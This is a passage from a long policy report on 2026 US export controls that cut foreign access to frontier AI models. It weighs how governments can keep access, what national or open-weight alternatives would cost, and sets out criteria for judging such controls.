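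Test results go out of date when the model changes. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai has since replaced GLM-5.2 with GLM-5.3, which it trained for cybersecurity work, and planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for publishing its weights. A customer who tests a new DeepSeek model through the API should not count on it as a self-hosted fallback until the weights are out, and should then repeat the tests on the downloaded copy.

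## What governments without a frontier model can do

A company that loses access to its model can look for another provider, but a government has to consider every hospital, bank and power company in the country, many of which may depend on the same few American models. Unlike a company, it can also negotiate with Washington, pay for national computing facilities or give its regulators a legal right to test models.

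### How allies reacted to the June order

Several governments had been trying to get access to Mythos since April. On 12 June, hours before the order, Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) reported that Canada, the EU and Japan were among those seeking access so they could prevent attacks. They also cited a January speech by Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who wanted "middle powers" to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers".

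The European Commission responded mildly at first, saying that the controls should not discriminate (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). A day later its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). The Commission then negotiated with the White House, since Anthropic could not restore access by itself (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*).

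Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. A single anonymous source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, The Next Web reported. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release, but this close working relationship with the developer did not help once the US government stepped in. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that Britain was in touch with Washington and would not comment on American export decisions, according to the official record, Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

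In Seoul, Sung Kim, founder of the start-up Upstage, called AI a "strategic national asset" and urged South Korea to become as self-reliant as possible, Gordon reported. India's government seems to have said little in public. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy's analysis in an Indian policy newsletter, pointed out that the new American testing system lets the US government help choose the "trusted partners" who get models early. This leaves other countries unsure who will have access.

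At the G7 summit in France that week, delegates discussed a scheme of that kind with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Jerusalem Post (2026) quoted diplomats as saying that the trusted partners could be countries or companies. A foreign government's ministries can decide who uses the model if Washington approves the country, but the government may have no say if Washington approves companies one by one.

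### Foreign access through Project Glasswing

Before June, Project Glasswing was the main way for foreign institutions to get access to a Mythos model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Many ran power, water, health or communications systems, and others maintained software that governments depend on. For most of the new organisations, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. ComplexDiscovery listed organisations reported in 14 countries, including Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

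It is unclear how many foreign partners were using a Mythos model when the order arrived. The order came only ten days after the announcement, and each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Moreover, the announcement concerned the earlier Mythos Preview, whereas Lutnick's letter named Mythos 5. Some reports count ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among those cut off. But an ENISA source had told Agence Europe earlier in June that its access was not yet confirmed, so the agency had probably been promised access but not yet received it.

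Access came back slowly and only in part. After the controls ended on 30 June, Mythos 5 was at first still limited to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. In August Anthropic gave more defenders some of the model's abilities through security companies and its own products, as ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes. ENISA got Mythos 5 in September, for defensive use only.

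By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. Techzine's source said Britain's institute had not received it either. Foreign institutions may regain access to a model and still be one version behind the Americans, which is a disadvantage in cyber defence.

OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The difference suggests that access depends heavily on the developer's willingness when the US government doesn't object.

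### The choices compared

The table gives rough figures for five choices, which a government can combine. The calculations behind the dollar amounts follow.

| Choice | Cost | Time | What the country still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate access | Little money, but possibly concessions on policy | Weeks to months | The US government and the provider |
| Train a national frontier model | About $0.35–1.7 billion for one large training run, plus research, staff and data | Years | Foreign chips, and often foreign investors and staff |
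| Adapt open-weight models | About $7 million a year in computer rent for 100,000 officials | Weeks to months | Foreign developers for new versions, and foreign chips |
| Pool resources | Tens to hundreds of billions of dollars between the members | Years | Foreign chips and the partners' agreement |
| Accept the risk | Nothing in advance, but the full loss in a cutoff | None | Everything it depends on now |

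### Negotiating access

A government can ask the US government for a place on a list of approved users, or ask the developer directly for access. This can take months. Anthropic proposed access for ENISA in late May and granted it in September, after the export order had interrupted the talks.

The EU can also use the AI Act. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Before then, it said it would use these powers to get access to Mythos if necessary, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Commission has not said whether this pressure worked on Anthropic. Inspecting a model helps regulators understand it, but the power to do so does not entitle others in the EU, such as hospitals, to use the model.

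In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to plan a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman insisted European legislation was "not up for negotiation". Omran Sharaf, a minister from the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the standards instead of having controls imposed on them. None of this seems to have produced a public agreement that obliges the United States to keep a model available.

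The US government has a programme for selling AI to its allies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes a senior official who said that American leadership depends on exporting AI "to allies around the world". Groups of companies offer a complete package, from chips to software applications. If the department approves ("designates") the package, American officials promote it to foreign buyers. The department had received 78 applications to the programme by early July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

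Designation gives a buyer very little assurance. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) lists four benefits: introductions to foreign governments, a place at events, priority in export control reviews and referrals for finance. All four go to the sellers, and only when officials think they serve American interests. The notice states that designation does not guarantee an export licence, and it makes no commitment that a model will stay available after a country has bought the package. The Commerce Department runs both the programme and export controls, so it could promote a package and later restrict the model in it.

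The programme also limits a buyer's fallback options by excluding packages with open-weight models developed by companies from "countries of concern", which include China. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the models or most of the hardware in a package for its own country. A government with a capable national developer might use this exception to buy American chips without committing itself to an American model.

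A firmer promise would have to limit what the Commerce Department can do. BIS could, for example, write a standing exception for named countries into the export regulations, as it has for some other goods. It would need to specify that a letter like the one in June could not override the exception, and it could still repeal the exception. A treaty would be harder to undo, but trade treaties usually let governments depart from them for national security, the reason given in June.

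Local data centres did not protect customers in June, but *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, suggests that hosting in France might give the country some leverage in negotiations. The paper's earlier examples of American cutoffs include Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him.

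### What a national frontier model would cost

Developers rarely publish what a frontier model cost to train, so any comparison has to rest on an estimate. Suppose that the final training run takes 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in the abandoned American rule on weights. A current model may well need several times more. An Nvidia B300 can do about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision, and a large run might achieve 40% of that:

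4.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^27 ÷ (6.5 × 10^18) ≈ 154 million chip-hours

The run would cost about $1.7 billion at the late November market price of $10.85 per chip-hour, or about $350 million at the $2.26 that SemiAnalysis assumed in its cost study. Neither figure includes staff, data or the many earlier experimental and failed runs, which can cost more than the final run.

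The EU plans to spend more than that. On 30 July the Commission opened a tender for up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Brookings, puts the budget at up to €10 billion of EU and national money, with at least €20 billion to come from private investors. The public share is worth about $11.7 billion, enough for seven training runs at the higher price.

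On these figures, Europe can afford to train a frontier model once. But the money is for building computing centres that many companies will share, and nobody has promised any of them a year's use of a whole site. A developer also has to keep training new models to stay near the frontier. Five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in 2026. The whole European budget, which is spread over several years, is about 5% of that.

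Britain is spreading its money more widely, with £500 million for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for an AI hardware plan, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chips. A minister said in Hansard (2026) that the £500 million is for early-stage start-ups, which rules out paying for a frontier model. Ministers told the Lords that they want "leverage", meaning technologies that other countries cannot do without. A country with such a technology might get better treatment in the next dispute, but a start-up needs years to become that important.

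Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed instead that the institute train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars", and the minister promised him a written reply. That budget is possible if it covers only computing. By the method above, a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's (3.3 × 10^24 operations) would cost about $5.5 million today. But V3 came out in December 2024, and a British model trained at that scale would not replace Fable 5.2.

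Japan's programme has much more computing power. A company called Noetra, with 44 investors and a mandate from a government agency, plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, mainly to develop models for robots and factories. Even if these chips were only as fast as the older B300s, they could complete the training run in the example in under eight months, and they are faster. The cluster could therefore also train a very large general model.

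South Korea has several groups of companies competing for government support. Brookings, citing the country's science ministry, reports that four Korean models from the first half of 2026 joined Epoch AI's list of notable models. For all of 2025, the list had 59 models from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. The count shows that Korean companies can build serious models, but not that any of those models matches the best American or Chinese ones.

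Most of these plans began before June. Britain announced its fund and South Korea started its competition before the order, and the EU first announced its gigafactories in February 2025. The order gave their supporters a better argument, but there is little evidence that governments committed much new money because of it.

### Are national models worth it?

Supporters of a national model argue mainly that it would secure continued access, because a letter to a foreign company cannot cut off a model whose weights are in the country. The French advisers call Europe's dependence on American and Chinese models a serious vulnerability and warn against giving up on building models. A government would also know what data went into its own model, which it cannot check for Qwen or Kimi.

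A downloaded Chinese model offers the same continuity as a national model for a tiny fraction of the cost. A national model becomes much more valuable if China stops publishing weights, or if the country will not trust a Chinese model for sensitive work. Tarassenko told the Lords that Britain should not rely on Chinese models "for obvious reasons". A government that agrees with him can still use American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo, at least while American companies keep publishing them.

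National models may also improve a government's bargaining position. A country that can keep its public services running without Claude or GPT has less to fear from a cutoff, and so less reason to give way in a trade dispute. This applies to ordinary office work but much less to cyber defence, the main use for which countries wanted Mythos.

The strongest reason for doubt is that most national models are far behind. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya says that no British model competes with Fable 5 and that the gap will not close quickly. France has spent years supporting Mistral, whose April model was about level with an OpenAI model from the end of 2024. But researchers from several universities and institutes argue in a memo published by the Paris Peace Forum that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier at much lower cost through clever design. That describes DeepSeek well but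 no longer fits Mistral.

Critics also say that a national model merely replaces dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. Brookings makes this point about Noetra, whose chips will all come from Nvidia. This is true, but losing access to new chips would take effect much more slowly than losing access to a model. An API can stop within hours, whereas chips already installed in Osaka would keep working for years after the supplier stopped selling new ones, which would give the government time to find other suppliers or wait for a change of policy in Washington. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips, which would extend that time.

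Public money for computers will achieve little if the people who know how to train large models stay in California. Such staff can be as hard to find as chips. The French advisers saw the June order as a chance to recruit foreign engineers whom it had shut out of their own employers' models, but they admit that few employers in France besides Mistral and the start-up AMI Labs offer work at the frontier.

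According to The Decoder, some European researchers want a huge joint investment, while others think Europe cannot catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. For a single medium-sized country, the case against training a general frontier model from scratch seems stronger than the case for it. The case for training a specialised model is better, especially where local companies, such as Japanese manufacturers, have data that American and Chinese developers lack.

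### Adapting open weights on domestic computers

Running an existing open-weight model costs far less than training one. Based on Spheron's test, a machine with eight B300 chips can generate about 60 million tokens from Kimi K3.1 Pro in an eight-hour day, enough for 12,000 officials if each used 5,000 output tokens. A civil service of 100,000 would need nine machines, which would cost about $6.8 million a year to rent at late November prices. Peaks in demand and spare machines might double that, and the government would also have to pay engineers and security staff.

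The government could have such a service running within months if it can get the chips. It could add its own laws and forms through retrieval and train the model further in a local language. Much of a ministry's work would not suffer as the model aged.

For most countries, running an open-weight model is the best value of the five choices. Brookings recommends open-weight models as a fallback when access to closed ones stops, and sees little point in duplicating a good open model "for symbolic reasons". The government or a domestic company should own the machines that run the model, to avoid another cutoff.

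### Pooling resources

Countries that cannot afford a frontier programme alone could share the large training runs and let each member adapt the results. According to the Paris memo, the cost is still within reach of countries acting together but may be too high for latecomers.

Canada and Germany have begun to cooperate on AI. In February they signed a joint declaration and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance for trusted partners (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In April the Canadian company Cohere made a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha, which *Cohere's European push highlights the rise of AI's middle powers* (Goldman, 2026) treats as part of a wider search for alternatives to American and Chinese technology. These steps are modest, and a declaration of intent does not fund computing capacity.

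Brookings estimates that a serious joint effort in industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. It proposes that the EU issue bonds to raise the money, but acknowledges that changing the EU's long-term budget requires every member's consent. Members also compete over who will host the computers and whose company will lead. A smaller project, such as one shared open-weight model with its own testing team, would avoid some of these disputes.

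The American government may object too. The EU, Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter saying that countries could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was a Chinese-led organisation, though the wording could also cover an independent project by American allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

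US allies have some leverage because American AI companies need European lithography machines and Korean memory chips. Brookings advises against threatening to withhold these exports, since that could start the confrontation the allies want to avoid. Even without threats, Washington has a reason to show restraint toward these allies that it doesn't have toward countries with nothing to withhold.

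### Accepting the risk

A government can also keep buying American services and spend its money on using them well. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, proposes that Britain and Canada work together on using AI across their economies and armed forces. Countries that used AI well would benefit from it sooner than countries that spent the same years trying to build a rival to Claude.

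This approach saves money until a cutoff happens. The more deeply the country has built foreign models into its services, the more a cutoff costs. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, another RUSI article, suggests that the June directive may be only the beginning of such controls.

A small country can reasonably decide not to build its own model, but it should at least know which of its hospitals and power companies would stop working if they lost access to a foreign one. It could require those few services to keep a tested fallback and leave everyone else to make their own arrangements. This would cost far less than even the smallest national model, and officials could start before their next talks with Washington.

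## Designing and judging an access control

Before cutting foreign users off from a model, an official should write down what the cutoff is for. The usual aims are to stop criminals from misusing the model, deny it to a rival's military, prevent distillation and keep an economic lead. A cutoff serves some of these aims much better than others, and it can weaken the economic lead it is meant to protect.

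### What blocking foreigners achieves

A ransomware gang can work from Ohio as easily as from Minsk, and the gang in Minsk can borrow an American account or download another model. How much misuse a ban prevents depends on three shares, which multiply. Suppose that 60% of the people who would misuse a model are foreign, that the ban keeps out 80% of them, and that half of those it keeps out can find nothing as good:

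0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

The ban would prevent about a quarter of the misuse and shut out every honest foreign customer. Nobody has measured these shares, but the last one shrinks as other models catch up. Open models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity in October, so even a perfect ban would give defenders only about that much extra time.

That time is valuable if defenders use it, which is an argument for giving them the model first, wherever they are. Hospitals in Lyon and Boston often run the same software, so a flaw that French engineers find and report gets fixed in both.

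Nationality is more relevant when the aim is to keep a model from a rival's military. But armed forces have good reason not to send their plans to an American company, which can read and keep them. They would gain more from stolen weights, so guarding the weights probably matters more than screening API customers. An intelligence service that wanted a single working exploit might still use the API, most likely through a front company in a permitted country.

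A ban on foreign customers is hardest to justify as a way to keep an economic lead, because it takes revenue from the leading companies and gives their competitors a chance to win those customers. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned in June that the American restrictions could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The market data from that summer do not clearly show a shift to Chinese models, though both restrictions were short.

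### The evidence on distillation

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks, so a single account might not look unusual.

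These are Anthropic's own figures and attributions, and they do not show how much the copying improved the Chinese models. An experiment by DeepSeek gives some idea of how much copying can help. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 describes training smaller models on about 800,000 samples, mostly written by R1. One of them, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by reinforcement learning instead.

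By that standard, 3.4 million exchanges could substantially improve a model, and 150,000 might be enough to teach it a narrow skill. But DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning to train on. Closed providers usually hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so a developer copying them learns less from the answers.

Anthropic already barred customers in China when distillers used false accounts and resellers to copy its models. They could have used the same methods to get around a ban on all foreigners. A provider is more likely to catch them by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike and by checking the identity of its heaviest users. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that American officials have considered trade restrictions, which would punish the copying but not stop it.

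### Whom to exclude, and how to check

A control can exclude people by nationality, location, ownership or end use, meaning what they do with the model. Each requires a different check.

| Exclude by | What the provider has to check | Who still gets in | Who loses access needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Each person's passport or immigration papers | Citizens working for a rival; people using borrowed accounts | Foreign staff, students and customers |
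| Location | Network and billing addresses | Anyone who disguises their location | Citizens travelling abroad |
| Ownership | Company records up to the ultimate parent | Front companies | Harmless subsidiaries of foreign groups |
| End use | The customer's purpose, and later its actual requests | Customers who lie well | Security researchers whose work looks like an attack |

Errors are a bigger problem than fees when a provider checks nationality. Suppose a provider has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous, and pays $1.50 for each online passport check. The fees come to $15 million, which a large company can afford. But if the check catches 90% of the dangerous users and wrongly rejects 1% of the others, it blocks 900 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. A passport also doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent resident.

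Checking organisations takes much less work than checking individual users. Lutnick took this approach on 26 June, when he let listed organisations use Mythos 5 regardless of their employees' nationality. But a list favours organisations that officials already know. In early August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had been approved and that nobody had published the criteria. She expects researchers, small firms and civil society groups to lose out because they have no standing to negotiate.

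A provider can also make the check depend on the risk. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet needs no check, a customer who buys billions of tokens could show company records, and a team that wants working exploits could describe its job and accept monitoring. This puts most of the burden on the few users who could do serious harm.

### Timing, scope and procedure

A government should review a model before its release if it can, because nobody has built anything on it yet. A later review is justified when new evidence appears, but customers then need notice or time to move their work. An official who thinks even a week's notice is too dangerous should be able to explain what an attacker could do in that week.

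The control should also restrict as few of the model's uses as possible. Filters that block exploit writing still allow translation and accounting, which a ban on the whole model would stop. Filters let some prohibited requests through, so a narrow control needs testing, and a government may reasonably block a whole model whose filters have failed badly.

De Mooy proposes a time limit on each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government named a legal power to delay it further and stated its grounds. She would allow only five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a short delay for more evidence, or restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons, with narrow redactions for secrets, and could appeal to a different authority.

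Releasing models by default when a review deadline passes puts pressure on reviewers to finish, but an overworked agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. The government could reduce that risk by keeping an emergency power, provided that each use is short and expires automatically.

### The American review system

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the Anthropic letter. According to the text, *Executive Order 14409* (2026) in the Federal Register, the review has three steps:

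1. Agencies measure a model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, although news reports often describe this as a 30-day review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so ordinary customers, at home or abroad, could wait much longer than 30 days.

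The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. Another section preserves departments' existing legal powers, which left Commerce free to use export controls against Anthropic. Developers also cannot sue to enforce the order's promises, because the order states that it creates no enforceable rights.

Officials finished the detailed framework at the start of August and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they would release.

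The government has refused to publish the framework. The order requires a secret benchmark but does not classify the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the government to release it (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, and on 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 relevant records.

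Its index of those records, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists the seven-page framework and 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners had clearance for early access to a covered model. The earliest message dates from 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, and the latest from 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing users before the rules were complete, and they continued to do so after the GPT-5.6 launch.

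Foreign governments have a particular reason to want the framework's text. One question Conner (2026) raises about this "de facto" licensing system, in his October Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, is whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. A ministry that hopes for early access cannot tell whether to approach the developer or the US government.

### The exception for open models

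The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them once released. An American developer could therefore apparently avoid the review by publishing a model's weights, which nobody can recall. A closed model goes through the full review even though its developer can switch it off at any time.

Reviewing closed models but not open ones makes little sense if the only aim is to prevent misuse. It is easier to defend on practical grounds. Export law mostly doesn't cover published weights, and closed models usually reach a dangerous ability months before open ones, so reviewing closed models gives officials some warning of what open models will soon do. This defence fails if an open model ever overtakes the closed ones.

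Chinese developers were never likely to join a voluntary American review. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that restricting Chinese models was a separate fight over access and procurement. Officials have considered requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee security and accept liability for breaches. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought leaving open models alone could help Chinese companies.

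### Whether it amounts to licensing

*What Should Be Done*, from the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), notes that its author called the order an involuntary pre-approval system as soon as Trump signed it, and argues that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 confirm this. The Center for American Progress, on the other side of politics, also considers the framework voluntary in name only. It argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, although no single step did.

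The White House maintains that companies need no approval, but this is hard to reconcile with the clearance messages in its own index, at least for early access. There is less evidence that companies need approval for general release. Nobody outside the process knows whether officials have ever told a developer that it could not launch a reviewed model, or whether a developer has launched one over their objections.

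"Licensing" is in one way too generous a word for the American system. Someone who applies for an ordinary licence can usually read the conditions, get a decision and challenge it, whereas a developer under this system may face the same delay without any of those rights.

### The case for discretion

Supporters of the American approach value its speed. Commerce acted against Fable 5 the day after Amazon's warning, whereas a formal rule can take months. If the danger had been as serious as officials feared, acting that quickly could have prevented attacks. But speed is a much better argument for a short emergency order than for an open-ended one. An order that lapsed after 14 days could have been issued just as quickly, and the government would have had to explain itself before renewing it.

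There are also good reasons for some secrecy. Developers could train their models on published test questions, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry the government. A columnist at Semafor adds that the government may not have a mature method to reveal, and compares the field to aviation in the 1920s. These arguments support hiding the test questions and technical findings, but not the time limits, outcomes or appeal process. De Mooy notes that export rules on encryption published the key lengths that triggered them, while the assessment methods stayed secret.

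Flexibility matters because any fixed threshold goes out of date. Training computation is easy to measure, but developers can stay just under a limit, and cheap further training can add dangerous skills afterwards. De Mooy would therefore use a published threshold only to decide which models to examine, and update it as the technology changes. The America First Policy Institute argues that the framework brings some order, because companies were already releasing powerful models in stages, each in its own way.

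The main criticism is that outsiders cannot tell a sound decision from an arbitrary or political one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that governments may need to block dangerous models, but objects that the June order followed no formal tests or agreed thresholds. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the lists of trusted partners are secret, so the public would not see any evidence if it had.

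Discretion also favours well-connected companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller laboratories were unhappy with it. Just Security argues that large developers may prefer private bargaining to a law because they expect to benefit from the bargaining. OpenAI's conduct only partly supports this, since the company accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but has also called for mandatory evaluations.

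Uncertainty about access burdens customers abroad even when nothing happens, because they have to prepare for a decision they cannot predict. If enough of them choose a weaker supplier for that reason, the control becomes less effective, because it reaches only people who use the controlled models.

### Bills in Congress

Several bills would put part of this system into law:

- **The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.** This draft would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for models above 10^26 training operations. It was still a discussion draft in July, according to Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
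- **The AI Incident Reporting Act.** The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident.
- **The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356).** Developers of certain models would have to evaluate them before deployment.
- **The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.** The Center for American Progress calls both early attempts to deal with some of the problems of restricting frontier models.

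The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would strengthen the government's power over foreign API users. None of these bills is known to have become law by early December.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to consider giving the government a clear, temporary power to restrict models, including open ones, with mandatory disclosure, access to courts and possibly a congressional override. Such a law would give the government firmer authority than it had in June, so it may not reduce cutoffs for foreign customers, although it could make them easier to predict. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any law licensing model weights should include free speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

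Congress could also leave the system voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns that this leaves gaps if developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if reviewers have too little time. The administration is extending voluntary commitments to cover safety inside the companies. In September six of them signed an accord on audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as "morally binding" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Independent audits could give a government better grounds for a restriction than a competitor's telephone call, if it were willing to publish them.

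### Seven tests

The tests below draw partly on De Mooy's questions and apply to any government:

1. **Aim.** Has the government named the harm it wants to prevent?
2. **Effect.** Would the people it excludes struggle to get the same ability elsewhere?
3. **Fit.** Does the control leave most harmless users alone?
4. **Verification.** Can the provider tell whom or what the control covers?
5. **Warning.** Could developers and customers have seen it coming from published criteria?
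6. **Review.** Does the government give reasons that someone independent can examine?
7. **Expiry.** Does the control end unless the government renews it?

| Test | The June letter to Anthropic | The Chinese draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Poor: cited military intelligence rules but did not explain the danger | Fair: lists the technologies China wants to keep or license |
| Effect | Doubtful: weaker models found the same flaws | Weak for published weights, stronger for unpublished know-how |
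| Fit | Fails: covered all foreigners, and Americans lost access too | Good: leaves API users alone |
| Verification | Fails: the provider could not check nationality in time | Mixed: size is easy to measure, a global top-ten ranking is not |
| Warning | Fails: took effect immediately | Good for the draft; poor for registration, which began at once |
| Review | Poor: no reasons, and courts were too slow to help | Mixed: fixed periods for ordinary licences, but a refusal might never become public |
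| Expiry | Fails: applied "until further notice" | Fair: no end date, but officials promise to remove outdated technologies |

Some of the tests matter more than others. In a real emergency, a government could justifiably skip the warning and withhold some of its reasons. It would then be even more important to pass the tests of effect and expiry, which show that the order does some good and will not outlast the danger. The June letter might have been defensible as a two-week suspension of exploit writing, backed by a test result that an independent expert could inspect.

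China's draft scores better mainly because MOFCOM wrote it in advance and did not restrict foreign use of the models. It scores lowest on effect, because it grants an automatic licence for publishing weights. Removing that licence would raise the score on effect but sharply lower the score on fit, because everyone abroad who runs Chinese weights would lose access to future versions, including the many users who are of no concern to Beijing.

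## How access controls affect international AI governance

Governments usually restrict frontier models for their own security, but the restrictions also affect what other governments will agree to. International AI governance includes the talks, shared tests and agreements that states use to try to manage risks that cross borders. In 2026 officials discussed AI at the G7, the United Nations and three meetings between President Trump and President Xi. None of these discussions is known to have produced a binding promise that a country would keep its access to a foreign model.

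### How controls could help cooperation

An agreement to keep dangerous models from criminals is worth signing only if each government can make its own companies comply. After the May summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would "set up a protocol" to keep models away from non-state actors, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). To honour it, the US government would need to be able to stop American companies from serving certain customers, and the Chinese government to stop Chinese companies from publishing certain weights.

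Both governments could probably enforce an international agreement on frontier AI. The June letter got two models switched off within hours, though its legal basis was doubtful. Under China's registration rule, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) learns of listed exports in advance, and a licence requirement would let it block some of them. But the controls don't show that either government wants such an agreement, and the two have not yet published a protocol for one. Using these powers without explanation can also put off possible partners, who may wonder whether the powers will be used against them.

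Controls could also slow the spread of dangerous abilities, giving every country time to prepare. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued before the May summit that Chinese models would soon pose risks comparable to those of Claude Mythos, and that a model built in either country could cause harm anywhere. In October, open models were about 195 days behind in cybersecurity. The order against Fable 5 lasted about 18 days, or 9% of that lag. Even those days probably helped little, because other models that could find the same flaws stayed on sale.

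A delay could also give Chinese officials time to stop or change the next open release if AI systems turn out to be dangerous in some unexpected way. Several Chinese experts told Webster that the Americans will probably discover such a danger first. Chinese officials would still need to hear about it, and the secrecy of the American testing system makes that less likely.

Two governments that restrict similar models also have something specific to negotiate about. The United States and China have each at some point written the same computing threshold into a rule or a draft. In July, one person expected the first US–China talks to cover basic terms such as the definition of a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The talks are not known to have produced a shared definition. A definition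 based on the current American test would be hard to agree on because the test relies on a classified benchmark that Chinese officials cannot see.

### Foreign evaluators and safety researchers

The June order took models away from people who were trying to improve the safety of those models or the systems around them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries.

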